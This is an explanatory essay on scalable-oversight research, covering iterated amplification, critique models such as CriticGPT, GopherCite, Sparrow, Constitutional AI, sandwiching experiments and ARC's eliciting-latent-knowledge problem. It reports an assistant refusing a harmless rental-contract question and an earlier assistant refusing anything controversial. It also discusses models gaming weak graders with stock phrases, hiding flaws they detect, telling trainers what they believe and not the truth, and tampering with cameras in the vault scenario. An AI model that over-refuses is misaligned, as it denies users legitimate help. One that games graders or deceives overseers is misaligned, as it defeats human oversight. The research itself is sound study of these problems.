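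More training on the whole tree made the team's largest model noticeably worse than its predecessor. They could not explain why and could not rule out a bug.

Language models can now read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need it split into parts, but the person judging the summary still does unless she has 12 hours to read the book.

Wu and colleagues describe the method as a specific version of iterated amplification. It kept the decomposition, but an algorithm chose the subquestions instead of a person. It also kept human judgement and extended it to books the judges hadn't read. The method came with no argument that honesty would win, and no step in the tree checked for false summaries. It also used the structure for only part of the training that amplification calls for. The next step in amplification is distillation, which here would mean training one model to go straight from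 book to summary. Wu and colleagues left this out because it needed a model that could take a much larger input, and because most of the computing went into the passages, so skipping the upper levels would have saved little of it.

### From splitting the task to criticising the answer

OpenAI's next experiment kept the answer whole and gave the labeller a model's critiques of it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) point out that amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all assume that people can check a model's help more easily than they can check the answer itself. For example, confirming a bug that somebody has pointed out is easier than finding it. Leike, Wu and Ouyang were again on the team, but Christiano had left OpenAI by then.

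A critic can point out a flaw anywhere in an answer, so nobody has to find a good way to split the task in advance. An opponent in debate does much the same, except that here nobody defends the answer.

The task was to summarise one aspect of a short text. In one example, a narrator describes his adventures with a quiet king, whom he thanks at the end as "Minecraft Steve". The model's summary set the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

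By imitating labellers, a single model learned to write summaries, judge whether a summary had flaws, describe a flaw, judge whether a criticism was fair, and revise a summary in response to criticism. Because the same model did all of this, any information it could use to write a summary should also have been available when it criticized one.

Labellers then listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find. Some worked alone, and others also saw eight criticisms from the model. Those who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the summaries the model had written, compared with 54% for labellers working alone.

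Someone who sees eight complaints may accept a few bad ones, so these figures could exaggerate the benefit. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had labellers write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each one.

| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms the summary's writer accepted as valid | 73% | 71% |
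| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The quality of the criticisms hardly fell, so the gain looks real. But more than half of the hidden flaws still went unnoticed, on texts that take about ten minutes to deal with.

A second experiment tested whether the model could explain every flaw it detected. The model wrote two answers to the same question, and the team tried two ways of picking the better one. The first used the model's estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. The second used its written criticisms, with people judging how serious they were. For summaries, the first way worked better, and its lead didn't shrink as the models grew. For addition problems and reading-comprehension quizzes, the second way worked better. The summary results suggest that the model detected flaws it didn't describe. Written criticisms can't help people find those flaws, and Saunders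 and colleagues warn that this may be a central difficulty of alignment.

They also note that a misleading criticism of a good answer may look just like a valid criticism of a bad one. Barnes and Christiano had run into the same problem with long arguments.

In 2024 OpenAI tried critics on work that programmers actually do. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews computer code. They trained it by RLHF, using bugs that people had planted:

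1. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written, added a subtle bug, and described it as a reviewer would.
2. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. Several critics reviewed the code, and the contractor ranked their reviews.
4. CriticGPT trained on these rankings.

The planted bug gives contractors a fact to judge reviews by. Without a planted bug, contractors agreed less about which review was better, and critics trained on those rankings were much worse.

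McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs. Raters who didn't know who had written each review preferred CriticGPT's to the contractor's over 80% of the time on planted bugs, and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own. The team estimated that a model without the special training would have needed about 30 times as much computing in its initial training to catch as many planted bugs.

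CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Contractors who started from its review and deleted what they disagreed with wrote reviews about as thorough as CriticGPT's own. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT, but still more than people working alone.

The team then ran the critic over ChatGPT training answers that a labeller had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critic, second labellers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Still, the results show that ordinary RLHF data contained errors that its creators had missed.

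No one measured whether any of this produced a better ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test, training one model with critic-assisted labels and another without, was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to a better model, but they note that critics can introduce their own biases, which training may exploit if they are consistent. They also used short code and did not study bugs spread over many lines, which would be the closest thing in programming to an obfuscated argument.

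### Ought and Elicit

Ought, a research nonprofit, studied whether people can divide real problems into parts, a question the 2018 amplification experiments had left out. Christiano sat on its board, according to AXRP's introduction of him. Ought called the idea factored cognition, and its early experiments, like the debates at OpenAI, used people in place of models.

In one experiment, which Ought published in 2020 as *Evaluating arguments one step at a time*, participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each person saw only one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. A claim passed if every step looked sound. The method exposed some false claims because a step in the argument looked implausible. But participants disagreed so much about individual steps that the method was unreliable even for arguments with only a few steps.

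William Saunders worked on that experiment before he moved to OpenAI, where he worked on models that write critiques. He and his colleagues later grouped the experiment with the physics debates and similar human trials, and called their results overall generally mixed.

When language models became good enough, Ought used them in place of the participants. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) describes the method, in which a developer writes a program that breaks a question about a scientific paper into steps for a language model. She runs it on questions with known answers, looks through a record of every step to find the one that went wrong, splits that step further or rewrites it, and runs the program again. Ought released the software for this as ICE. "Iterated" refers to the developer's revisions. The model does not train on the results, so it does not become more capable.

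Ought valued this way of working because people can check the steps even when they can't check the answer, as with a forecast about the distant future. But *Iterated Decomposition* reports that most of the splits helped by letting the model make better use of long texts. A model that handles long texts well would have less need for the splits, as with the novels.

The work contributed to Elicit, Ought's research assistant, which searches for scientific papers and extracts information from them. Elicit became a separate company in 2023. By then Ought had moved from asking whether a crowd of people with almost no context could solve a hard problem together to asking whether a particular chain of steps helped a researcher read the literature. The second question is easier to test, but answering it reveals less about amplification.

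### Two objections

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that many problems don't split into parts. Companies and research groups have long tried to divide up difficult work, and they find it hard. Someone has to understand a problem well before she can cut it into pieces that others can solve without talking to each other, and by then she may have done most of the work. If so, a person using amplification still has to do the hardest part of the job.

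Christiano partly answered this in the 2018 paper, which says the split can be clumsy as long as the composite does slightly better than one copy. He also never claimed to know that splitting would work for every task. In 2021, Wu, Christiano and colleagues called it an open question which natural tasks people can decompose.

The experiments give some support to Wentworth's view but don't settle the question. He would predict the mistaken marriage proposal and the disputes over single steps. But an algorithm split the novels by length, without regard to plot, and the model was GPT-3. A person who could ask "who is speaking, and what has he just said?" would have understood the dance correctly. Neither OpenAI nor Ought trained a model to choose such questions on a realistic task.

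Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had raised a different worry in 2018. Even if the small steps worked and each copy faithfully did what the person would have done, he doubted that many short, limited pieces of thinking would add up to a brilliant scientist's understanding. And if they did, he still saw no guarantee that the whole system would have the same goals as its parts. A clerk can carry out every line of a calculation correctly without knowing what it is for. Training adds a further problem, because a model that learns to imitate a person will not be an exact copy, and Yudkowsky thought that the danger might lie in the differences.

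Christiano replied that the copies don't have to be exact. He hoped for a model that helps people notice and correct its mistakes. He expected a model that roughly had this tendency to help its trainers strengthen it in the next round, so that errors would shrink instead of piling up. For rare but catastrophic failures, he wanted separate safeguards, such as searching for inputs that make a model misbehave.

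Their disagreement is about what happens over many rounds. A single round of summarising or criticising can't show whether errors shrink or grow.

### The rounds that nobody ran

None of the projects at OpenAI or Ought ran amplification's repeated rounds with a language model on real questions. Wu and colleagues stopped before distillation. Saunders and colleagues listed training on assisted judgements as a next step, followed by "critiquers of critiquers". Two years later, McAleese and colleagues still described critique as only the first step of recursive reward modelling, and did not know when a second step would make sense or whether it would work.

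Several papers from 2025 and 2026 do run repeated rounds, but they use different methods in each round. The name "amplification" can also mislead. *SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline in which a larger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek works through 5 million tasks to teach a smaller one, whereas amplification was meant to use a weaker model to train a stronger one.

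*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) comes closer. A small Qwen3 model attempted planning problems, a filter kept some of the attempts, and the next generation trained on those. By the fifth generation, performance had more than doubled in every domain the researchers tested, and the later models found much longer plans than the first. No person divided the problems or combined the answers. The researchers warn that when users do the filtering by choosing what to keep, their choices act as a hidden reward that developers may find hard to control.

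*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) tests whether such a model learns something new or only gets better at producing what it could already do. It uses puzzles in a small programming language for changing strings of text, where a computer can check every solution exactly. Each round of training on its own verified solutions improved the model. But when the original and trained models both got a large number of attempts at each puzzle, the original overtook the trained one in every run. Training had helped the model find good answers in fewer attempts, but had not expanded the range of puzzles it could solve. The title calls this weaker effect "amplifies", which is nearly the opposite of Christiano's meaning. The longer plans in the Qwen3 experiment may have a similar explanation, if the first model could also have found them with enough tries.

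The result suggests that a model won't gain the missing ability just by training repeatedly on its own attempts. This doesn't refute the 2018 scheme, in which the new ability should come from a person and several copies of the model working together, but it suggests that the scheme depends entirely on whether people can split the problem.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) bears on the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano. The researchers repeatedly trained language models on their own outputs and tracked traits such as flattery and hostility to people. The traits usually persisted or faded, which mildly favors Christiano's side. They grew reliably in one setting, where the same model kept training from round to round on preferences between answers. Starting each round from a fresh copy of the original model stopped the growth. Amplification also keeps training the same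 model from round to round, but the model learns by predicting answers rather than from preferences, so the experiment doesn't settle whether flaws would grow under amplification.

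## Training assistants at DeepMind and Anthropic

By 2022, two of the 2018 authors, Irving and Amodei, were responsible for conversational assistants. Irving led the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, and Amodei had left OpenAI for Anthropic. Assistants answer questions about almost anything, so the paid raters whose choices train them often can't tell whether an answer is right. Irving's team gave raters quotations to check and narrower questions to answer. Anthropic had a model do part of the rating. Both groups described debate as a method they had still to try.

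### Answers with a quotation attached

Language models make up convincing falsehoods, which a rater has to either accept or look up. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) tried to spare raters the search. Their system, GopherCite, is a version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher that backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Irving supervised the project with Nat McAleese, who later led OpenAI's work on CriticGPT.

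1. The system sends the user's question to Google Search and collects the top results.
2. GopherCite reads part of one page and writes an answer followed by a quotation. The software restricts the quotation to text that appears on the page.
3. It does the same with the other pages, producing up to 64 candidate answers.
4. A reward model scores the candidates, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

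The reward model was trained on 33,242 pairs of answers that people had compared. For each answer, a rater first decided whether it was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation by itself was enough to convince her that the whole answer was true. She then chose the better answer. Both the rater and the reward model were given the quotation without the rest of the page, so neither could take account of a later paragraph that contradicted it.

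On 115 short factual questions, raters found the answers from the best version of GopherCite both plausible and supported 80% of the time. Answers and passages that human annotators had picked out of Wikipedia scored 83.5%. On 121 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, GopherCite scored 67%. It could reply "I don't know" when the reward model gave its best answer a low score. When it skipped the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, its results rose to about 90% on the factual questions and 80% on the Reddit questions.

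But a quotation can support a false answer. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite replied "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that firemen burn them, and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. On TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that tend to elicit false answers from models, raters judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% true and informative. This is partly because GopherCite has to support its answers with quotations, and few web pages state that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so it has little to quote in support of the true answer.

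Menick and colleagues suggested debate as a remedy for selective quotation. A study can sound convincing even if several others failed to repeat its result, and a second model could look for quotations that report those failures. An opponent might also help with claims that no short quotation can establish. To show that no US president was an AI researcher, GopherCite would have to list every president's occupation. In a debate, the claim would stand if the opponent couldn't name a counterexample.

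That rule treats an opponent's silence as evidence, which made obfuscated arguments so effective in the physics debates. It seems safe enough for questions about presidents, because there are few of them and a single name would settle the question. A judge would have less reason to rely on the opponent's silence about a long chain of reasoning.

### Sparrow and its rules

Six months later the team extended the approach to whole conversations. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) introduced Sparrow, an assistant that decides whether a question needs a web search. They built it on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Irving was again one of the supervisors.

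The team divided good behaviour into 23 rules, each short enough for a rater to understand without reading the others. For example, Sparrow was not to make threats, offer financial advice or claim to have feelings. In one task, raters picked the best of several replies. In the other, they received a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it in conversation, and reported whether they had succeeded.

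These tasks produced two kinds of reward model, one that predicts which reply people will prefer and one that estimates the probability that Sparrow has broken a given rule. DeepMind then used both to train Sparrow by reinforcement learning. During training, Sparrow often wrote the user's statements as well as its own, extending conversations to as many as 12 statements. Some conversations began with questions from people, and others with hostile questions written by Chinchilla. When Sparrow talks to a user, it drafts four replies without a search and four with search results, then uses the reward models to select one.

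To test whether specific rules helped, the team collected 1,078 conversations with an earlier version of the assistant. In about half of them, raters tried to make it break one particular rule, and in the rest they tried to make it say anything harmful. Other raters then judged the transcripts. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, their agreement was 0.53 when they applied specific rules and 0.37 when they judged harm in general. A reward model trained on the specific judgements also recognised violations better. But at least 19 of the conversations aimed at harm in general contained harms that no rule covered.

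Sparrow's rules are a kind of decomposition, but they split the standard for a good reply instead of the question. A rater who knows no medicine can check whether Sparrow gave medical advice, but the rules don't help her judge whether the advice was right.

When Sparrow gave evidence for its answer to a factual question, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. The researchers also checked the claims in a small set of ordinary conversations themselves and judged about 80% of the answers true or mostly true.

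Sparrow did no better than the untrained assistant at following the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules to spare the raters distress, and web searches often found convincing pages supporting a medical answer or even a stereotype. When a question gave too little information to answer, training made Sparrow less willing to say so and more inclined to guess based on stereotypes.

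The team had chosen conversation as the task partly to gain experience for a later project, in which people would supervise models by discussing their behaviour with other models. To show why such discussion is needed, they describe a disagreement among themselves. A user had asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend, hoping to trick it into assuming the user's gender. Sparrow said in passing that it was "clearly not a male". One researcher complained that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A colleague pointed out that it had explicitly avoided doing so, and the first researcher agreed that the reply was good. Someone else then noticed that Sparrow seemed to imply that it had a gender itself.

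Several of the system's designers thus needed a discussion to judge a few lines of text. Glaese and colleagues thought that capable models could supply the same corrections, and called debate the adversarial version of this idea. They expected that people and models would also have to cooperate to clear up misunderstandings. They noted that the evidence from single rounds of criticism was mixed. Criticisms had helped OpenAI's labellers find flaws in summaries, but explanations had not made people more accurate in another experiment. They left debate to future work.

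### A constitution in place of some raters

When Anthropic's raters chose the less harmful of two replies, they rewarded its earlier assistant for dodging the question, and it learned to refuse anything controversial. People also couldn't read tens of thousands of ratings and tell what standard they reflected. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote the standard down as a list of principles and had a model apply it. The paper's 51 authors included Amodei and Amanda Askell, who three years earlier had co-written a paper with Irving calling for social scientists to work on AI safety.

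The method has two stages. The first improves the assistant's replies by self-criticism:

1. A model that people have trained only to be helpful receives a request meant to provoke a harmful reply. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. The model receives a principle, chosen at random from 16, and an instruction to criticise its reply. It writes that breaking into the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
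3. The model rewrites its reply to remove the fault. It now advises against the idea.
4. Criticism and revision repeat with other principles, for four revisions in all.
5. A new copy of the underlying language model learns to give the revised replies directly.

The second stage follows RLHF, except that a model makes the comparisons about harm:

1. The assistant from the first stage writes two replies to each harmful request.
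2. Another model, the feedback model, reads the replies along with a principle and indicates which is less harmful. One principle asks which reply a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.
3. A reward model learns from these choices, mixed with human choices about helpfulness.
4. The assistant trains by reinforcement learning against the reward model.

The feedback model gives a probability for each reply, and the reward model is trained on these probabilities instead of a simple choice between the replies. A 60–40 preference therefore counts for less than a 95–5 one. In one version, the feedback model writes out its reasoning before it chooses. This pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so the team limited them to between 40% and 60%. Without the limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme replies.

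The team had 182,831 harmful requests, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model. The feedback model made one comparison for each request. People supplied 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, but their only feedback about harm was the principles and a few worked examples.

Crowdworkers then talked to different assistants and chose between their replies. At the same level of helpfulness, the assistants trained on AI comparisons were less harmful than one trained on human comparisons, and they hardly ever dodged a question. The test somewhat favoured the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer replies that explained the assistant's objections over replies that only refused. The people whose comparisons trained the other assistant had not been told this, so some of the improvement may come from a clearer standard, which human raters could also have applied.

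With too much training, the assistant became harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to almost every reply. The feedback model had favoured such replies in moderation, and the assistant learned to overdo them.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the criticisms improved the revisions, by asking the model to revise its replies without criticising them first. Small models did worse without the criticisms, but large ones did about as well. When the researchers read the largest model's criticisms, they found that many were inaccurate or exaggerated, even though the revisions that followed were usually less harmful. They kept the criticisms because these might show people how the model had reached its revision. Anthropic's method did not penalise the model for inaccurate criticisms, whereas in a debate the other side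 could rebut them and win the point.

### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

A month before that paper, Anthropic published *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether people can get correct answers from a model that is often wrong. The experiment used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable work from the model without expert help, and experts check the results at the end. This lets researchers test oversight methods while somebody still knows the right answers.

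Amodei was again a co-author. The team used two sets of multiple-choice questions, one from practice exams, many in specialist subjects, and the other about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes for each story. They could ask an Anthropic assistant with 52 billion parameters anything and reset the conversation at any time. The team used existing answer keys in place of the experts.

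| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Four people alone, votes combined | 66% | 50% |
| Model alone, one attempt | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts with reasoning | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Human experts, from earlier estimates | 90% | 94% |

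A person with the model did clearly better than either alone. On exam questions, participants learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. To check its answers, they asked it whether each possible answer was true or false, resetting the conversation in between, and looked for contradictions. One participant called this a way to "cross-examine the assistant's answers". Barnes's team had designed cross-examination for debate on the same principle. For the stories, participants asked for quotations and searched the text for them, much as GopherCite's raters relied on quotations to check its answers.

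The results are encouraging but come from only eight people. The two groups originally had five members each, but the team excluded one from each group who scored 84% and 89% without help, because the experiment required people who knew less than the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question. This probably taught them little about the next question, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% from the first half to the second. But it showed them which ways of questioning the model worked, feedback that nobody supervising a model on unsolved problems would have.

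The model also made people more confident than they should have been. On exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, while accuracy with the model was 75%. At 99% confidence, the combined vote of four people was wrong on about one exam question in five and one story question in eight. Some participants believed false claims because the claims sounded plausible and they couldn't check them.

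Bowman and colleagues concluded that plain conversation was not good enough for high-stakes uses, and listed debate among the methods to try next. Their participants had used only a helpful assistant that made mistakes but was not set up to mislead them. The researchers thought debate would be a harder and more realistic test, because a model that has to defend a wrong answer will argue for it as persuasively as it can.

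### The missing opponent

Set against the five components of the 2018 proposals, the work at both companies looks like this.

| Component | GopherCite and Sparrow | Constitutional AI | The oversight experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition or adversarial structure | Separate rules; people and a model try to provoke violations | A model criticises its own replies | Only the participants' own questions |
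| Training by that structure | Partly, on rule judgements and hostile questions | Partly, on revised replies | None |
| Human judgement at the base | Yes | For helpfulness; for harm, only through written principles and examples | Yes |
| An argument that honesty wins | No | No | No |
| Reach beyond what the judge could check alone | A little, because quotations save a search | Not tested | Yes, on questions with known answers |

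Sparrow's adversaries tried to make it misbehave, whereas an opponent in a debate tries to show the judge where an existing answer is wrong. DeepMind did not reward any model for telling a rater that Sparrow's quotation was misleading, and Anthropic did not reward any for catching a bad revision. Each model criticised or supported a single answer without facing a rebuttal.

Constitutional AI is closer to amplification than to debate. A model that criticises and rewrites its reply does better than the same model answering once, and a new model then learns to give the improved reply directly, which is the distillation step. Anthropic used a page of principles in place of the person at the centre of amplification's loop. It also ran the cycle only once, on faults that a crowdworker could usually see without help.

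Neither company claimed that its method made honesty the winning strategy. Glaese and colleagues called their goal "correct" instead of "honest" because their methods did not address honesty directly. They wrote that doing so would need other tools, such as ways to inspect a model's internal workings.

### Models as graders today

In 2022 Anthropic used a model to grade its assistant, but only for harm. Developers now seem to use such grading much more widely, though the evidence is indirect. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he believes the leading companies have trained models against their own critique since o1, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering. As he describes it, a model does a task, a model judges the result, and that judgement serves as the reward. He added that he was not certain of this, because he had not worked at one of these companies during the period.

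The inference is plausible. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but it can't check in the same way whether a plan is sensible or an essay is clear, and human raters are slow and expensive. A model can grade this work instead. Irving thinks this works for such tasks up to a point and then fails.

He described the companies' overall approach as a mixture of training a model to have a good character, having models supervise themselves and each other, and monitoring the results closely. He said Anthropic explains its values to the model at length and imposes only a handful of fixed rules, while OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more weight on deference to people. He was less sure about DeepMind.

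Under this approach the grader's values matter a great deal, because a good grader should guide the next model towards good behaviour even where people can't follow the work. Irving illustrated the difficulty with a thought experiment in which a perfectly good superintelligent model supervises its own training from the beginning, and all goes well. In reality, the weaker and less reliable model has to come first.

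### Whether good behaviour carries over

Irving traces his doubts about this plan to the argument with Amodei at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, when they sketched their positions on a blackboard. Irving did not share Amodei's trust that good behaviour would carry over as models surpassed human ability.

Irving was describing his opponent's view from memory, and Amodei might put it differently. In 2022 Bai and colleagues, including Amodei, wrote more cautiously that AI supervision might keep up with powerful systems if the supervisor's abilities grew with theirs and if it stayed aligned with human goals, though Irving doubts the second condition.

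One of his reasons came from Sparrow. The team had trained it mainly to answer factual questions, and it had become fairly good at not saying racist things. After they also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions without racism but would readily write "incredibly horrible poetry about racism".

The interviewer objected that this was a weak model by today's standards, and that a more capable one would surely apply a ban on racist statements to poems. Irving replied that he had recently asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, a question about his rental contract, and it had refused to answer, as if he were planning a cyberattack. He agreed that better models probably generalise better, but thought developers were relying on this too heavily.

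Sparrow failed by applying its training too narrowly, and Claude Fable by applying it too broadly. These are two anecdotes, and they provide little evidence about models that surpass people. Anthropic's results from 2022 are also inconclusive. On 438 test comparisons, larger models were better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless reply, as Amodei would expect. But a model can recognise good behaviour without behaving well, and the crowdworkers who tested the finished assistant had conversations similar to those in its training.

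Irving's more general argument comes from Go. A model that trains against an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that beat this opponent but lose to a better one. He said the same thing happens to him when he plays too many weak opponents. A grader that can't keep up with the model it grades is like the weak opponent. The model learns to produce whatever the grader accepts, and Constitutional AI's stock phrases are a mild example of this.

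The comparison suggests that the grader has to improve along with the model, which is also the first of the two conditions in Anthropic's paper. Irving and Amodei differ on whether the improvement will continue in the right direction. Irving thinks a model that starts out close enough to good behaviour could correct itself as it grows, but that small faults could also get larger with each round. He knows of no strong argument for expecting the better outcome.

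Irving learned much of his thinking about safety from the people he now disagrees with. In an earlier interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, he recalled that Amodei and Christiano already had well-developed ideas about safety when he joined OpenAI, and that he built on them. As he saw it, the developers' plan was to rely on practical safety measures and monitoring, which they hoped would last until AI systems could do the safety research themselves. He thought the plan might work, but that the measures could all fail for the same reason, and that nobody could be confident of success until it was over.

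## Christiano's Alignment Research Center

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on the theory of alignment. He stopped training models, while Irving and Amodei trained assistants. That December he told the AXRP podcast that he had spent years writing code, "and now I just stare at whiteboards." ARC's evaluation team later became METR.

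Christiano was looking for a training method that left no plausible scenario in which the AI ends up killing everyone. The method also had to work about as well as ordinary training and cost about as much, because he feared that developers would otherwise use the unsafe version. He gave himself roughly a 50% chance of finding one. He also thought it fairly plausible that a competent team could align powerful systems with the best existing methods, in which case he should be helping people apply them. His theoretical work was meant for AI systems that reason in ways people can't follow.

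### What splitting a question can't supply

Christiano told the AXRP podcast that amplification could not discover the height of the Eiffel Tower, because no series of simpler questions leads to it. Someone has to measure the tower, and a language model can state the height only because its training data contained it.

A very large team could in principle split up the learning instead, by reading all the training data and drawing its own conclusions. But in amplification, copies of the model answer the subquestions, so the model must also be able to do each of the smaller tasks. A trained model may know how tall the tower is without being able to extract that fact from a pile of web pages, as its training did.

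Christiano thought that amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling shared a rough upper limit, since anything an AI learns through them must eventually break down into pieces that a person can do alone. He acknowledged that others might dispute this. He worried about the kind of knowledge a model would use to predict which of two infrastructure bills will turn out better. Such knowledge might rest on patterns in the data that nobody has put into words.

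### The diamond in the vault

If people can't work out what a model has learned, they have to get the model to report it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu called this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in a 2021 paper of the same name. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras.

1. A model learns to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, such as locking a door.
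2. A search program tries many sequences and picks the one whose predicted video looks best to a person.
3. Some sequences keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, and the video looks just as good.

OpenAI's trainers had a small version of this problem with the robot that only seemed to be holding an object, but they could tell what it was doing. A more capable system could tamper with the cameras in ways that nobody would notice, or even understand.

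But to predict that the video will still show a diamond after a break-in, the model probably has to keep track of the thief and the photograph. The obvious way to get that information out is to train the model to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" and reward the answers that people believe are right.

Two different models could do well in this training. One, which researchers call a direct translator, looks up what the predictor has inferred about the diamond and reports it. The other, a human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

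| What happens | What the video shows | What a person believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | It's there | It's there | It's there |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty stand | It's gone | It's gone | It's gone |
| A thief takes it and leaves a photograph | Diamond | It's there | It's gone | It's there |

The trainer can't tell the models apart in the first two situations. In the third, she marks the true answer wrong and the false one right, so training favours the simulator. She could leave out every case she might get wrong, but then the two models score equally well. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that training then doesn't favour telling the truth over telling the questioner what she already thinks. Which model emerges depends on which is easier for the network to learn.

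Extra cameras don't solve the problem. If the trainers hide a camera and use it only to test the finished model, they can catch a simulator that gives the answers a person would give after watching the ordinary video, but not one that has inferred the hidden camera's existence and answers as if the person had seen its footage too. In a debate, an opponent could tell the judge that the diamond is only a photograph, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a real diamond, so debate doesn't help the judge if the tampering is too subtle for her to check.

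### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano described to AXRP how he worked on such problems:

1. Imagine something that training might produce and that would lead to disaster despite every known precaution. He usually wrote a few lines of code for the AI, a sketch of a very simple world, and an assumption about what training tends to find.
2. Cut the story down to its simplest parts.
3. Design a training method that would have produced something better in that case.
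4. Look for a new story in which the improved method fails.

Christiano didn't mind if the stories were unrealistic, because simple cases are easier to think about and he hoped the right method would handle unlikely cases as well as likely ones. He also left sudden catastrophes for later and assumed that no single decision could do much damage. Under that assumption, trainers could keep correcting a model while it worked, as long as they could tell good results from bad.

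One of Christiano's proposals was close to amplification and debate. He considered a model that stores what it knows as sentences, applies rules of inference to derive new ones, and takes whichever action it concludes will get its reward button pressed. Because the model's knowledge is useful even though its goal is not, Christiano proposed training the same machinery to state its conclusions to people. A person might be unable to judge the hundredth conclusion by itself, but she can check it after seeing the previous ninety-nine. People could then use what the model knows to choose actions that lead to a world they like.

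The counterexample is a model that represents the world as atoms bouncing around, not in sentences a person could follow. The model could easily find the action that leaves the fewest atoms in a room, but nothing in its calculations corresponds to people or happiness. It can still talk about both, because it predicts what cameras and microphones will record, including what people say. If people reward it for answers they agree with, it will learn to predict what a person would say about the scene, like the human simulator in the vault example.

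Christiano also proposed a method he called imitative generalisation for facts like the height of the Eiffel Tower, and Barnes wrote an explanation of it. In this method, a search procedure writes a reference manual, and people use the manual on a task with known answers, such as predicting the next word of a web page. The procedure adjusts the manual until it helps people predict as well as possible. The tower's height would end up in the manual, where everyone could read it.

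This fails because much of what a network learns is hard to express in text. A network that simulates atoms might need a billion numbers. Searching for a manual containing that many numbers is far harder than training the network, and someone who had the manual could work out where the atoms were but not where the people were. Skills cause a similar problem. An image classifier may have learned that a certain kind of curve often belongs to a book, but describing the curve in words takes far more space than the network needs.

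Christiano and his colleagues also tried training methods that penalised slow or complicated translations of the model's knowledge, or that checked answers against each other. For example, a model that reports barking should usually also report a dog. These methods weren't enough either. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for outside submissions, ARC wrote that for every strategy it had thought of, it could describe a case where the trained model would answer simple questions wrongly despite having the knowledge to answer them correctly. ARC added that such cases might never come up in practice. Its counterexamples show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, which is a much weaker result than a failure in a real model.

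Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a more fundamental doubt about the whole approach. As Christiano described their view, a system can become very intelligent only in pursuit of some goal, so its knowledge may be impossible to separate from that goal. Critics at the AI companies were more likely to think he was worrying about unrealistically alien systems, or that he would keep returning to the same problems until he gave up.

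### Estimating without proof or samples

The last idea Christiano described in 2021 was to look at why an answer passed a consistency check. If a network's reports of dogs and barking agree for a simple reason, such as a single weight inside the network, that is a better sign than if their agreement depends on thousands of details of the input. Using this idea in training requires a mathematical definition of an explanation, which ARC has worked on since 2022.

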